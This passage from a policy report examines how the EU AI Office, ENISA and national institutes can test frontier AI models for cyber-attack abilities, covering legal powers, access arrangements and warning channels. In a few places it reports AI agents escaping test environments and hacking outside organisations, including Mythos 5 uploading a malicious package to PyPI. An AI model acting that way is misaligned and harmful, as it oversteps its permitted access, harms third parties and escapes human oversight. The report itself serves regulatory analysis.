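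Whether a legal right would have helped in September depends on how Britain enforced it. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. This would put pressure on a company that wanted British customers for a general product. Since the White House had only made a request, the company could have refused it by citing its legal duty in Britain. The condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. It would also have been of little use against a formal US export ban like the one reportedly imposed on Anthropic's models in June, because an American company that had to break either British or American law would almost certainly obey its own government.

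A legal right to model access would therefore protect AISI best against a reluctant developer and least against a determined US administration. It would still be a useful fallback if AISI kept its voluntary agreements for the deeper access that a law cannot easily secure. Those agreements are still developing, and AISI has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should also rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers around Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. AISI could set the standards for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify firms that meet them. The government could then require these tests for the AI it buys, without needing a new right to inspect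 every model.

This would give AISI useful work during any future interruption, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff. Purchasing rules would apply only to products offered to the British government, so the government would learn nothing from them about a more capable model that an American company was still withholding.

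## The EU AI Office's powers to test models under the AI Act

The European Commission can legally demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, whereas AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In the first four months it used them to request information, but it does not appear to have made any company hand over a model for testing.

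The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, formally gives the power to test models to the European Commission. Under Article 88 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models and must assign the work to its AI Office.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public safety or security, from the abilities of the most capable models. Article 51 puts a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also add a model with equivalent abilities or effects, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

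The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters, it would take 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed it.

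The threshold is simple to apply but does not measure what a model can do. A small model trained intensively on hacking might stay below it and still attack networks better than a large general chatbot. The Commission could designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to find out what the model could do. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not a systemic risk, but must base the argument on the model's abilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

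Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The Office may therefore hear about a model before training is finished. Open-weight models are not exempt. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Act relaxes some paperwork for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

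### What the developer must do

*Article 55* of the AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives developers of these models four duties. They must test their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model cause harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and protect their models and the computers they run on from attack.

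Under these duties, a company can still sell a model that can carry out cyber-attacks, but it breaks the law if it fails to check for that ability or does too little about the risk.

Article 55 is short, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote the code, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed. A company that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another adequate way.

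The code's safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The code defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. This includes making attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out, and greatly increasing the damage attackers can do, for example by automating the search for flaws. A developer that measured only what its model can do alone, as AISI did on Zero Energy, would therefore cover only part of the risk.

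Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, test their models for systemic risks. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. They also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to the model after launch, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

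Article 55 of the Act requires testing but does not mention outside testers. The commitment to use them comes from the code, which allows exceptions. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could matter a lot for cyber tests, because few organisations can run difficult ones. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, which overstates the law.

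The code also gives a signatory five days to send a first report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

### From a request for information to a fine

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
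| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The Office consults the AI Board, and either has too little information to judge compliance or is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To require risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the developer has had a chance to reply |

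In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". It usually starts with these and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The AI Office also doesn't have to use its powers one after another. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". A company could therefore be fined for obstruction even if nobody showed that its model was dangerous.

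*Article 92* of the AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office two grounds for testing a model. The Office may check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the information it requested is insufficient. It may also investigate a model's systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" suggest that the Office can also investigate these risks without an alert, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* presents an alert as the trigger. If so, the Office could test a model in an emergency without waiting for the developer to answer questions or for the panel to agree on an alert.

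If the test confirms a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. For cyber-attacks, this might mean stronger filters or stricter vetting of users. Article 93 appears to allow this even if the developer has broken no rule, because the power depends on there being a serious risk. Instead of imposing measures, the Commission can also make the developer's own promises legally binding.

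For the largest developers, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Formal steps such as a request for information restart that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

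### What the implementing rules add

Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under these rules, the Commission can request a model's weights, access from inside the company, and access to the computers that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model. The request can cover everything the company's own employees can use, and the company must not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

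On paper, this is better access than AISI gets. The rules do not mention testing with safeguards off, but the Commission can ask for a version without refusals if employees have one. A filter that blocked every attack would certainly hinder a cyber test. With the weights, the Office could retrain a model to see whether users could restore skills that the developer had removed. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the service. AISI needed that kind of capacity to complete 12 long runs on Zero Energy in four days. The rules do not specify who pays for the tokens.

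The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging of what testers do on the developer's servers, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. It would still need a way to verify that the logging was off.

The rules also let the Commission order interim measures against a developer, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. An alarming test result is therefore not enough on its own, but evidence that the developer had never tested for cyber-attack abilities might be.

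The Commission can find outside testers by keeping a standing list, appointing members of the scientific panel directly or using an ordinary procurement procedure. It must consider whether a tester shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. These checks guard against conflicts of interest but make recruitment harder. For example, a security company's contract to test an OpenAI model would count against it if the Commission later wanted to hire it to test an Anthropic model. The contract would not automatically disqualify the company, so the Commission can weigh its independence against its skill. The developer can object to the choice of tester.

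### How the Commission protects confidential material

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone who works for it on a case to protect trade secrets and source code. Outside experts must have suitable security arrangements before the Commission appoints them, and must maintain those arrangements throughout their appointment. Developers send documents to the Office through EU SEND, a secure platform run by the Commission.

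Secrecy is harder to keep when the Commission wants to fine a company, because the company has a right to know the case against it. The Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, if the company asks, provide all documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can see the unredacted file, but they may not show it to the company.

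A developer's outside experts might therefore see the Office's private hacking tasks. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm to whoever supplied it. But if the Commission withheld the test, the developer would find it hard to show that a fault in the test had caused the result. Even AISI's experts overlooked the router mistake in Zero Energy, so a developer would have good reason to ask to see the test.

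### Who else takes part

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Office can then choose to use any of its powers.

Each member state has one representative on the AI Board. The Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but does not need its approval. Through the consultation, 27 governments learn that the Office has doubts about a particular model, which could make it harder to keep an evaluation secret.

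Article 84 provides for "Union AI testing support structures", organisations that the Commission designates to carry out tests and to give independent technical advice on request to the Commission, national authorities and the Board. For cyber tests, such a structure could own the ranges and employ the specialists, so the Office would not have to build everything itself.

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale obey EU law, supervise many AI systems but not general-purpose models. Under Article 88, they can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if this is necessary and proportionate for their work. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the Office about the model's developer, and according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, their complaint can provide the factual basis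 for an inquiry.

### The national security exclusion

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body exercises them, and does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a commercial model that an intelligence agency also uses, but the AI Office cannot tell that agency what to test or demand its results. The EU's treaties also allow a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

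A government might choose to share a classified result with the Office anyway. The result would be awkward to use as evidence against a developer, because the Commission has to disclose the documents it bases its findings on. It would be more useful as a tip, after which the Office could run its own test and base its case on that. The Office could normally keep the tip secret, because a company's right to see the file does not cover the Commission's correspondence with national authorities.

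This works only if the Office can reproduce the finding. An intelligence agency may disclose that a model can break into a certain kind of network but withhold which tools and instructions it used. If the Office then tested the model with a weaker scaffold or a smaller token budget, it might wrongly conclude that the agency had exaggerated.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials were already discussing that summer's hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic before the new powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler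 leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests on 26 August.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after launch. It sent a separate set of requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies.

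Mondaq described the requests as legally binding, but they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq also explains that, for certain AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is wrong or misleading. The position for general-purpose models is less clear. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request, but Euractiv reported that a company that ignored the first request would get a second before it risked a fine for not answering. The August requests were probably a formal first step that carried a fairly weak threat of a fine. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that all the companies that received the security questions replied.

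In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report without independently confirming it, said that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents but the Office considered them insufficient.

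On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter reporting duties will help only when developers also monitor their tests better.

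It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents under investigation. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore doubt that it applies to agents that escaped from tests, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

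The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, which supports the companies' position. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, and this requirement would mean little if the Act did not apply before launch. The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale when it escaped from a test. By mid-October, the Commission had not found any breach of the Act.

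If the law applies only from launch, the Office cannot demand an unreleased model, and AISI's voluntary access would begin earlier than the Office's legal access. The Commission can argue that the law applies before launch because its interim measures include keeping a model off the market, a power that would be of limited use if it could never examine a model before launch. Either reading would do little to help the Office test a model that its developer does not offer in the EU, such as one reserved for American organisations.

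### If a national unit found a dangerous ability

Suppose an evaluation unit in an EU country tests an American model sold in Europe. The model takes over a simulated company network in most of its attempts, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program.

The flaw is the most urgent problem. The unit would tell the program's maker, directly or through the national cyber authority. It could also warn the model's developer, which might be able to block this kind of attack within days. The unit can do both without the AI Office's permission.

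The Act has no special channel through which national evaluation units can report to the Office, but the unit has several options.

| Whom the unit tells | What that person or body can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office directly | Question the developer or start an evaluation | No duty to respond |
| The national market surveillance authority | Formally ask the Commission to use its powers | The request must help with the authority's own tasks |
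| The scientific panel | Issue a qualified alert | The panel must be convinced, which takes time and evidence |
| The country's representative on the AI Board | Raise the matter with other governments | The Board only advises |

Telling the Office directly is probably fastest. An alert from the panel would then give an evaluation a firmer legal basis. A unit within an intelligence agency might be allowed to share only its conclusion.

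The Office would probably first ask the developer whether it had tested for this ability and what it had found. If the developer already knew about the ability and had strong safeguards, the Office might be satisfied or ask for improvements. If the developer had missed it, the Office could consult the Board and demand access to the model to run its own test. The Commission could then require better safeguards or, in the worst case, withdraw the model from the EU market. It could also fine the developer if the original testing was poor enough to break the Act.

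The AI Act sets no overall deadline for this process. If the Office took two weeks to question the developer and consult the Board, three to arrange access, and four to run and analyse the tests, it would have its own result after nine weeks, about half of AISI's shortest estimate of how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Cyber authorities would therefore need to warn potential victims before the Office had finished its evaluation.

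Once an open-weight model is released, the Commission could only stop the developer from distributing more copies in the EU. A fine might make the developer more careful next time, but warning defenders about the released model would do more good than any order to the developer.

### Whether the Office has the means to use its powers

After the news about Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied with staff numbers and said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become compulsory in August, as Pisonero Hernández reported. The Commission later said the AI Office had established the "structures and competencies" it needed. In October, Virkkunen again defended the EU's tools as sufficient.

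The Office needs the ability to test a model as well as the legal right to access it. The Commission's claim is convincing for requests for information, which it sent three weeks after its powers began, but less so for difficult cyber tests. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). AISI took five months to make Zero Energy and about two more to make its testing site safer after the July incident. The Office took part in a joint cyber exercise with AISI and Australia, but the exercise used public tasks and open-weight models, which are much easier to handle than a closed model with its safeguards off.

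The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler, and can bring in outside testers. It can also require developers to explain their own tests, so it does not have to repeat all of them. Because the Commission prefers to start with dialogue, the lack of any announced evaluation does not prove that it could not carry one out.

But the Office may need stronger evidence than AISI does, so it would have to test more carefully with fewer people. AISI could simply disclose the mistake in Zero Energy. If the Commission based a fine on a test with a similar mistake, the developer's lawyers would use that mistake to challenge the fine in court.

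The Commission also faces political pressure from the United States. After the EU fined Google about $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar response, so the Commission has another reason to act only on test results it is sure it can defend.

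## The EU cybersecurity agency's access to advanced models

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by agreement with the companies. This was the EU's first access to the American models that worried governments most in 2026, and the AI Office's legal powers played no visible part in it. On 10 September the Commission said that ENISA was testing both models, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI had published results on Mythos Preview within two weeks of that announcement.

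### From the spring requests to the September tests

Table.Media's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the Commission spent the spring asking, without success, for ENISA to be allowed to test Mythos. European institutions still largely lacked access in mid-May, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Mistral, a French AI company, was building an alternative for banks that also lacked access.

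In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, warning that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asking for ENISA to get access. The Next Web reported that Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model.

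Anthropic made its own offer of access to ENISA in late May, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and the news became public on 2 June. The company planned to add ENISA to Project Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos only for defence (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*).

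ENISA could not start work until the EU had set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a source close to the talks who said the priority was to agree terms and a framework for secure access.

Neither side appears to have published that framework. It probably set out who could log in, what the model could connect to and where ENISA would keep its findings, since a list of unrepaired flaws in European software would be very useful to an attacker. ENISA also had to be able to contain the model. On 9 September, the day before the Commission's statement, Anthropic published an assessment of how four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious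 package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

The US government caused some of the delay. In June it put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that barred all foreign nationals from using them, so Anthropic had to switch both models off worldwide. The controls accounted for only 18 days of a wait of more than three months. Two other obstacles probably mattered more. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 was afterwards available only to approved American organisations, and that the two sides argued for months over the nature and scope of ENISA's access.

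ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September. By October the agency was also testing how well Mistral's models could find, fix and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

### What is unknown about the tests

Anthropic made its offer before it released Mythos 5, so because of the delay, ENISA received a newer model than the one first discussed. The Commission's spokesman confirmed that ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

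The Next Web pointed out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA was testing. It is also unclear whether either company switched off its model's refusals or cyber classifiers, how many tokens ENISA could use, and whether its staff could read the models' reasoning.

Without these details, a poor result would be hard to interpret. If GPT-6 Astra failed to attack a test network, for example, its safeguards might have stopped it.

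ENISA does not appear to have published any results by early December. Its November assessment of cybersecurity in the EU kept the threat level at "substantial" and did not yet count the effect of AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). That rating covers the two years to July 2026, so it could not have reflected the September tests.

On 3 December the Commission responded to a new warning from American agencies that advances in AI could weaken encryption. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed with the assessment. He cited no European test in the remarks quoted in 24hod.sk's *Únia v reakcii na varovania na riziká AI pre šifrovacie systémy* (2026).

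### Access for defence and access for evaluation

An organisation with access for defence uses the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own software. An organisation with access for evaluation studies the model itself to judge how much harm it could do and whether its safeguards would prevent that harm.

A hospital's security team wants a model that keeps working reliably on its systems, and has little use for an unfinished checkpoint. An evaluator needs that checkpoint, preferably with safeguards off, and a test network that the model can safely attack. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats using models for defence and evaluating them as separate activities that need different skills and resources.

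Techzine reported that ENISA's access to Mythos is explicitly limited to defensive use. In practice, that limit is not entirely clear, because a defender may have to exploit a flaw on a test copy of a system to show that the flaw is real, and will learn something about how dangerous the model is by doing so.

| | A flaw in a product | A dangerous ability in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software | The model takes over a test network without help |
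| What ENISA can do | Tell the maker and the national incident team, and advise users | Advise governments and defenders, and inform the AI Office if the terms of access allow it |
| What ENISA cannot do | Make the company repair the product | Order the developer to add safeguards, fine it or withdraw the model |
| Main reason for secrecy | Attackers could use the flaw before a fix is available | The developer may have restricted what ENISA can disclose |

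Under the AI Act, the AI Office is the regulator, not ENISA, so the September announcement does not show that anyone had checked whether Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra complied with EU law. The Next Web nevertheless called ENISA a regulator and presented its tests as an early example of the Act at work.

### The Action Plan of July 2026

The Commission presented the plan on 7 July, while ENISA was still waiting for access to Mythos. The plan assigns evaluation, access and defensive testing to separate projects.

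| Project | Who leads it | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity for AI models | Commission | 2027 | Still planned in late November |
| Blueprint for structured access | Commission, with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | Still planned in late November |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Last quarter of 2026 | Still planned in late November |
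| Guidance on AI-powered threats | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 | ENISA published a first note in July |
| Better handling of software flaws | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 | A platform for makers' reports opened in September |

The first three entries in the last column are based on the European Commission's web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which still described this work in the future tense when it was last updated on 24 November. This is fairly weak evidence, because the Commission may have left its July wording in place while the work went on. But with about five weeks of the quarter left, it had not announced the Blueprint or the platform on that page.

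The European Commission plans a call for organisations to set up a European body or group that can test AI models before release, and its work must include cybersecurity. The Commission expects the evaluator to be operating in 2027, according to *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU. A good European one would make it harder for developers to skip external testing on the grounds that they could not find a suitable evaluator. The new evaluator would test what models can do and how well their safeguards work, but it would not certify that a model complies with the law.

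The AI Office has already hired a consortium of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and the French national testing laboratory LNE to study the risk of AI-assisted cyber-attacks, build evaluation tools and carry out assessments on demand (ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). This contract appears to be separate from the capacity planned for 2027.

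The Blueprint will give guidance to developers that restrict access to their most capable models. It will set out criteria for deciding which European authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers should get access, and what security they must have in place. The Commission also wants developers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes. Clear criteria might have shortened the talks over Mythos, in which the two sides had to work out ENISA's terms from the beginning.

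The Blueprint will not create any new obligations for developers, so a company could still refuse access despite the guidance. It will also contain contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access, as the US government had done a few weeks before the Commission published the plan. The EU could prepare substitutes, such as open-weight models, but it could not use the Blueprint to regain access to the original model.

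Banks, power companies and public authorities will be able to try out AI models on the testing platform before using them on real systems. ENISA will control who can use the platform and will combine the results. The Commission prefers to adapt existing cyber ranges and to build new ones only for sectors that have none.

Users must bring their own access keys, pay their own costs and choose their own tools and methods, so a hospital without a Mythos account will not be able to test Mythos on the platform. Differences between users' set-ups will also make the results hard to combine, although this matters less for a power company that only wants to know whether a model works with its own equipment.

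### How a warning would travel

ENISA would spread a warning mainly through two European networks. The CSIRTs Network connects the national computer security incident response teams, the technical staff who handle attacks. EU-CyCLONe connects the national authorities that manage large cyber crises and brief political leaders. ENISA provides the secretariat for both.

Suppose ENISA's staff find that Mythos 5 can use an unknown flaw in a widely used remote-access program to take complete control of a system within an hour. ENISA would first tell the program's maker, so it could start on a fix. The CSIRTs Network could then pass technical advice to the national teams, including ways to protect systems until the fix was ready. EU-CyCLONe would become involved if attacks began in several countries or seemed likely to. The AI Office would need to know about the model's ability, but not most details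 of the flaw.

ENISA used part of this route for a paper on frontier AI. According to the version history in ENISA (2026), the agency had an internal draft on 4 May and sent it to both networks on 8 May. It spent the next month incorporating their comments, circulated the final text under embargo on 18 and 19 June, and published it in July. An urgent alert would move much faster. The AI Office is not among the listed recipients, but the Commission, which has seats on ENISA's management board, could have passed the text on.

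The law requires some of this information to reach public authorities, but the duties fall mainly on companies.

| Information | Who must report it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that attackers are already exploiting | The product's maker | Authorities, through the EU's Single Reporting Platform |
| A serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | The model's developer | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
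| An outside evaluation of such a model | The developer, if it has signed the code of practice | The AI Office |
| A flaw that ENISA finds with AI before anyone exploits it | No specific duty in the Action Plan | Whoever ENISA chooses to tell |
| A dangerous ability that ENISA notices in a model | No specific duty in the Action Plan | Whoever ENISA chooses to tell, if the terms of access allow it |

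The duty on makers began on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. It covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, so it would not apply to the remote-access flaw in the example until attackers began using it. Before then, other countries' incident teams would depend on ENISA or the maker to tell them about the flaw.

The exchange between ENISA and the AI Office is also largely voluntary. The Commission's Action Plan describes no procedure for sending worrying results from the defensive testing platform to the Office, and the AI Act does not name ENISA as a recipient of developers' incident reports. The Office might learn that a company's agents had broken into a European network before ENISA did, even though ENISA supports the people who must respond. Staff would presumably talk in an emergency, but a written rule would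 be more reliable, especially when a developer's contract or trade secrets make officials cautious.

Even if warnings arrive quickly, there might be too many to handle. One company told ENISA that it had identified about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and almost 500 in the same quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, it found about 500 a day. ENISA acknowledged that it and the national teams might need more capacity to deal with such numbers.

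National teams vary a lot in readiness. According to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026), ENISA's November report gave them an average maturity score of 54.76 out of 100 and found that the EU still lacked a shared, complete and timely picture of a crisis. ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, said that frontier models and recent cyber incidents in cooling systems across the EU had exposed "operational gaps" and a need to share information promptly (Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*).

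The longest delay may come after a warning arrives. Help Net Security reported that 45% of the IT service management providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. Their customers would benefit little if EU institutions acted a day sooner. Some of the response may have to be automatic. According to ECO, the Commission's own IT department is planning automatic measures, under human supervision, for attacks that could spread or steal data before staff can intervene.

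### Whether Europe depends on American goodwill

In the Action Plan, the Commission complains that access to the best models often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes", and warns that others could "suddenly switch off" the systems Europe relies on. The plan's evidence on how fast the danger is growing also comes from outside the EU, since it cites AISI's research on the length of cyber tasks that models can complete.

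The history of ENISA's access supports the complaint. Anthropic decided when to offer access, and the US government then cut off all foreign users. When ENISA did receive a model, it was no longer the newest. OpenAI was quicker, but it also acted by choice.

The Commission's reply rests partly on its legal powers. Since August it has been able to demand access to a model and require its developer to reduce risks. These powers work well for evaluation, at least for models on sale in the EU. They do much less for defence, because the power to investigate a model does not give ENISA or a hospital the right to use it to search for flaws in their own software. The Next Web reported that the Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic.

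The Commission also argues that no single model is indispensable. When Anthropic made its offer, Regnier said that Mythos was "not one off" and that a new wave of powerful models was coming. His prediction came true within months with GPT-6 Astra. Competition makes one company's refusal less damaging, but it offers little protection against the US government, which can restrict several American companies at once. In September, the US government asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI.

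The Commission's answer to that problem is to develop European models. ENISA's tests of Mistral could show how far behind European models are, but the agency has not published any scores. The main difficulty is money. The Commission estimates that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors, to build its own frontier AI. It has set aside €200 million for AI and cybersecurity research under the current EU budget. Even €100 billion would be more than 30 times the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September, in the largest funding round ever for a European technology company.

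Open-weight models are a cheaper option, and the Commission encourages organisations to start using them now. No government can switch off a copy that a European agency runs on its own computers. In a July paper, ENISA suggested that open models might match the frontier models of the time within 9 to 12 months, or between April and July 2027 if counted from publication. AISI's estimate of the lag, published the same month, implied that an open equivalent of Mythos Preview could appear between August and November 2026. If AISI is right, European defenders will control a model of that strength sooner than ENISA expected, but attackers will have it too. Organisations that planned around ENISA's dates would then have several months less to prepare.

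## France and Germany: national units inside the EU

France has had a national institute for evaluating AI since January 2025, and Germany opened one on 31 August 2026. Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a general-purpose model or make it safer, because the AI Act reserves those powers for the European Commission. Each can test open-weight models freely, test closed models when the developer agrees, and advise its government on what the results mean for the country.

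### What the AI Act leaves to national units

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the Act also defines systemic risk by a model's effect on the EU market and by harm that can spread widely, not by how exposed any one country is. For example, a model that was unusually good at attacking a control system used mainly by German water companies might endanger Germany without posing a systemic risk under the Act.

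A national unit can also examine models that the Act's strictest rules don't cover. Pralle and colleagues want the German institute to cover specialised models, such as models of genetic code that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The equivalent for cyber-attacks would be a small model trained only to find software flaws. Pralle and colleagues also warn that too broad a definition of frontier AI could overstretch the institute.

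If a unit finds grounds for action against a developer, it has to make the case to the AI Office, either directly or through one of the other bodies in the Act.

### France's network of existing bodies

The French institute, INESIA, brings together four public bodies, according to LNE (2025): ANSSI, the national cyber authority; Inria, the research institute for computer science; PEReN, a team of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms; and LNE itself, the national measurement and testing laboratory. InDiplomacy reports that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads INESIA. ANSSI is part of the same secretariat.

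The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) called INESIA a first in Europe. That can be true only within the EU, because the UK's AISI is older. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) described INESIA's mission as uniting the main national organisations already working in the field, which is a more modest purpose than creating a new laboratory.

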